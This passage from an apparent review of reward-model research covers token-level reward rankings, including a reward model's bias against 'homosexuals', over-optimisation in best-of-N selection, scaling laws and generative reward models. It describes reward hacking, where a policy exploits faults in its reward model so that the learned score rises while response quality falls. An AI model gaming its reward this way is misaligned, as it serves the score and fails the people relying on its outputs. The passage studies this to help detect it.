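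Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs, profanities and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly had fragments of computer code at the bottom, but its second-lowest token was "homosexuals", which scored lower than "jihadists". Christian and colleagues think this happened because such groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If so, this is another case of causal confusion, and people can recognise it without knowing any machine learning.

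The rankings also depended on the language model each reward model was built from, even after accounting for RewardBench scores. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. With an adjustment for how positive each word is, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Reward models may therefore inherit preferences from their original training on text, in addition to those they learn from human labels.

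The search covers every possible answer only for answers of one token. A vocabulary of 128,000 gives about 16 billion answers of two tokens, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to guide their search for longer answers. A reward model that learned mostly from longer responses may also behave unusually on single words. The low score for "homosexuals" is good evidence of a fault in the reward model, but it doesn't show how a policy trained on that model would write about gay people.

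### Optimising against a frozen reward model

The retraining test needs the least adaptation, because it resembles the normal way of training language models. Developers often train a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons, freeze it, and then use it to train a policy. Unlike McKinney and colleagues' relearners, which start with random weights, the policy starts as a capable language model. A penalty usually keeps it close to that starting point, and the KL divergence, K, measures how far it has moved.

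If training goes too far, the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the responses levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), researchers usually measure it by scoring the responses with a second reward model that played no part in training. The gap between the two scores shows how much the policy is exploiting faults in the first model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in 2023 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They found that the gold score first rose in proportion to √K and then declined, as reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

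Aouad and colleagues studied how this depends on the number of comparisons, M. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and picked the response with the highest learned score out of N. For this method,

K = log N − (N − 1) / N

so picking the best of 100 gives K = 3.6, and picking the best of 8,192 gives K = 8.0.

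The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Their theory gives a limit on the improvement:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold scores among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001 (an invented figure), log(2pM) is about 6.4. Raising K above 6.4 then doesn't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

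The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies and only selected or reweighted responses from the original language model. They leave tests with policy training and human labels to future work.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models by training policies on them. Its reward models are language models that write their judgements as text, and some write out their reasoning first. Those that reason first were more accurate on fixed test data but usually produced worse policies. Larger reward models generally produced better policies, though partly trained reward models sometimes did better than those that had finished training. Another learned reward model, rather than people, scored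 the policies, so the policy results also depend on how well that model matches human judgement.

This resembles McKinney and colleagues' finding that ranking rewards by their samplers would have put them in the wrong order. It also weakens the case for ArmoRM and Li's trees, which is based on their accuracy on fixed pairs. A readable reward model could beat an ordinary one on RewardBench and still train a worse policy.

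*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. The survey also reports that DPO and similar methods get worse in much the same way at high K. These methods don't train a separate reward model, so there is no reward network to examine when this happens.

### How far each approach transfers

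Retraining tests carry over best to reward models for text. Testing with altered responses also carries over well, and text is in one way easier to alter than images, because a rewritten paragraph can still be an ordinary paragraph. But the evidence so far covers only changes in scores, not what policies learn. Readable structure carries over only to the last step of the reward calculation, and there seems to be no published test of whether attribute scores help people find faults. Preprocessing has almost nothing to simplify when a reward model scores only finished responses.

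Nadaf proposes an experiment that combines probing with retraining. Researchers would leave one quality, such as correctness, out of the evaluation of a reward model. They would then use the software to predict which quality a policy will neglect, and test the prediction by training a policy. Nadaf calls this the boldest test of the software but hasn't yet run it.
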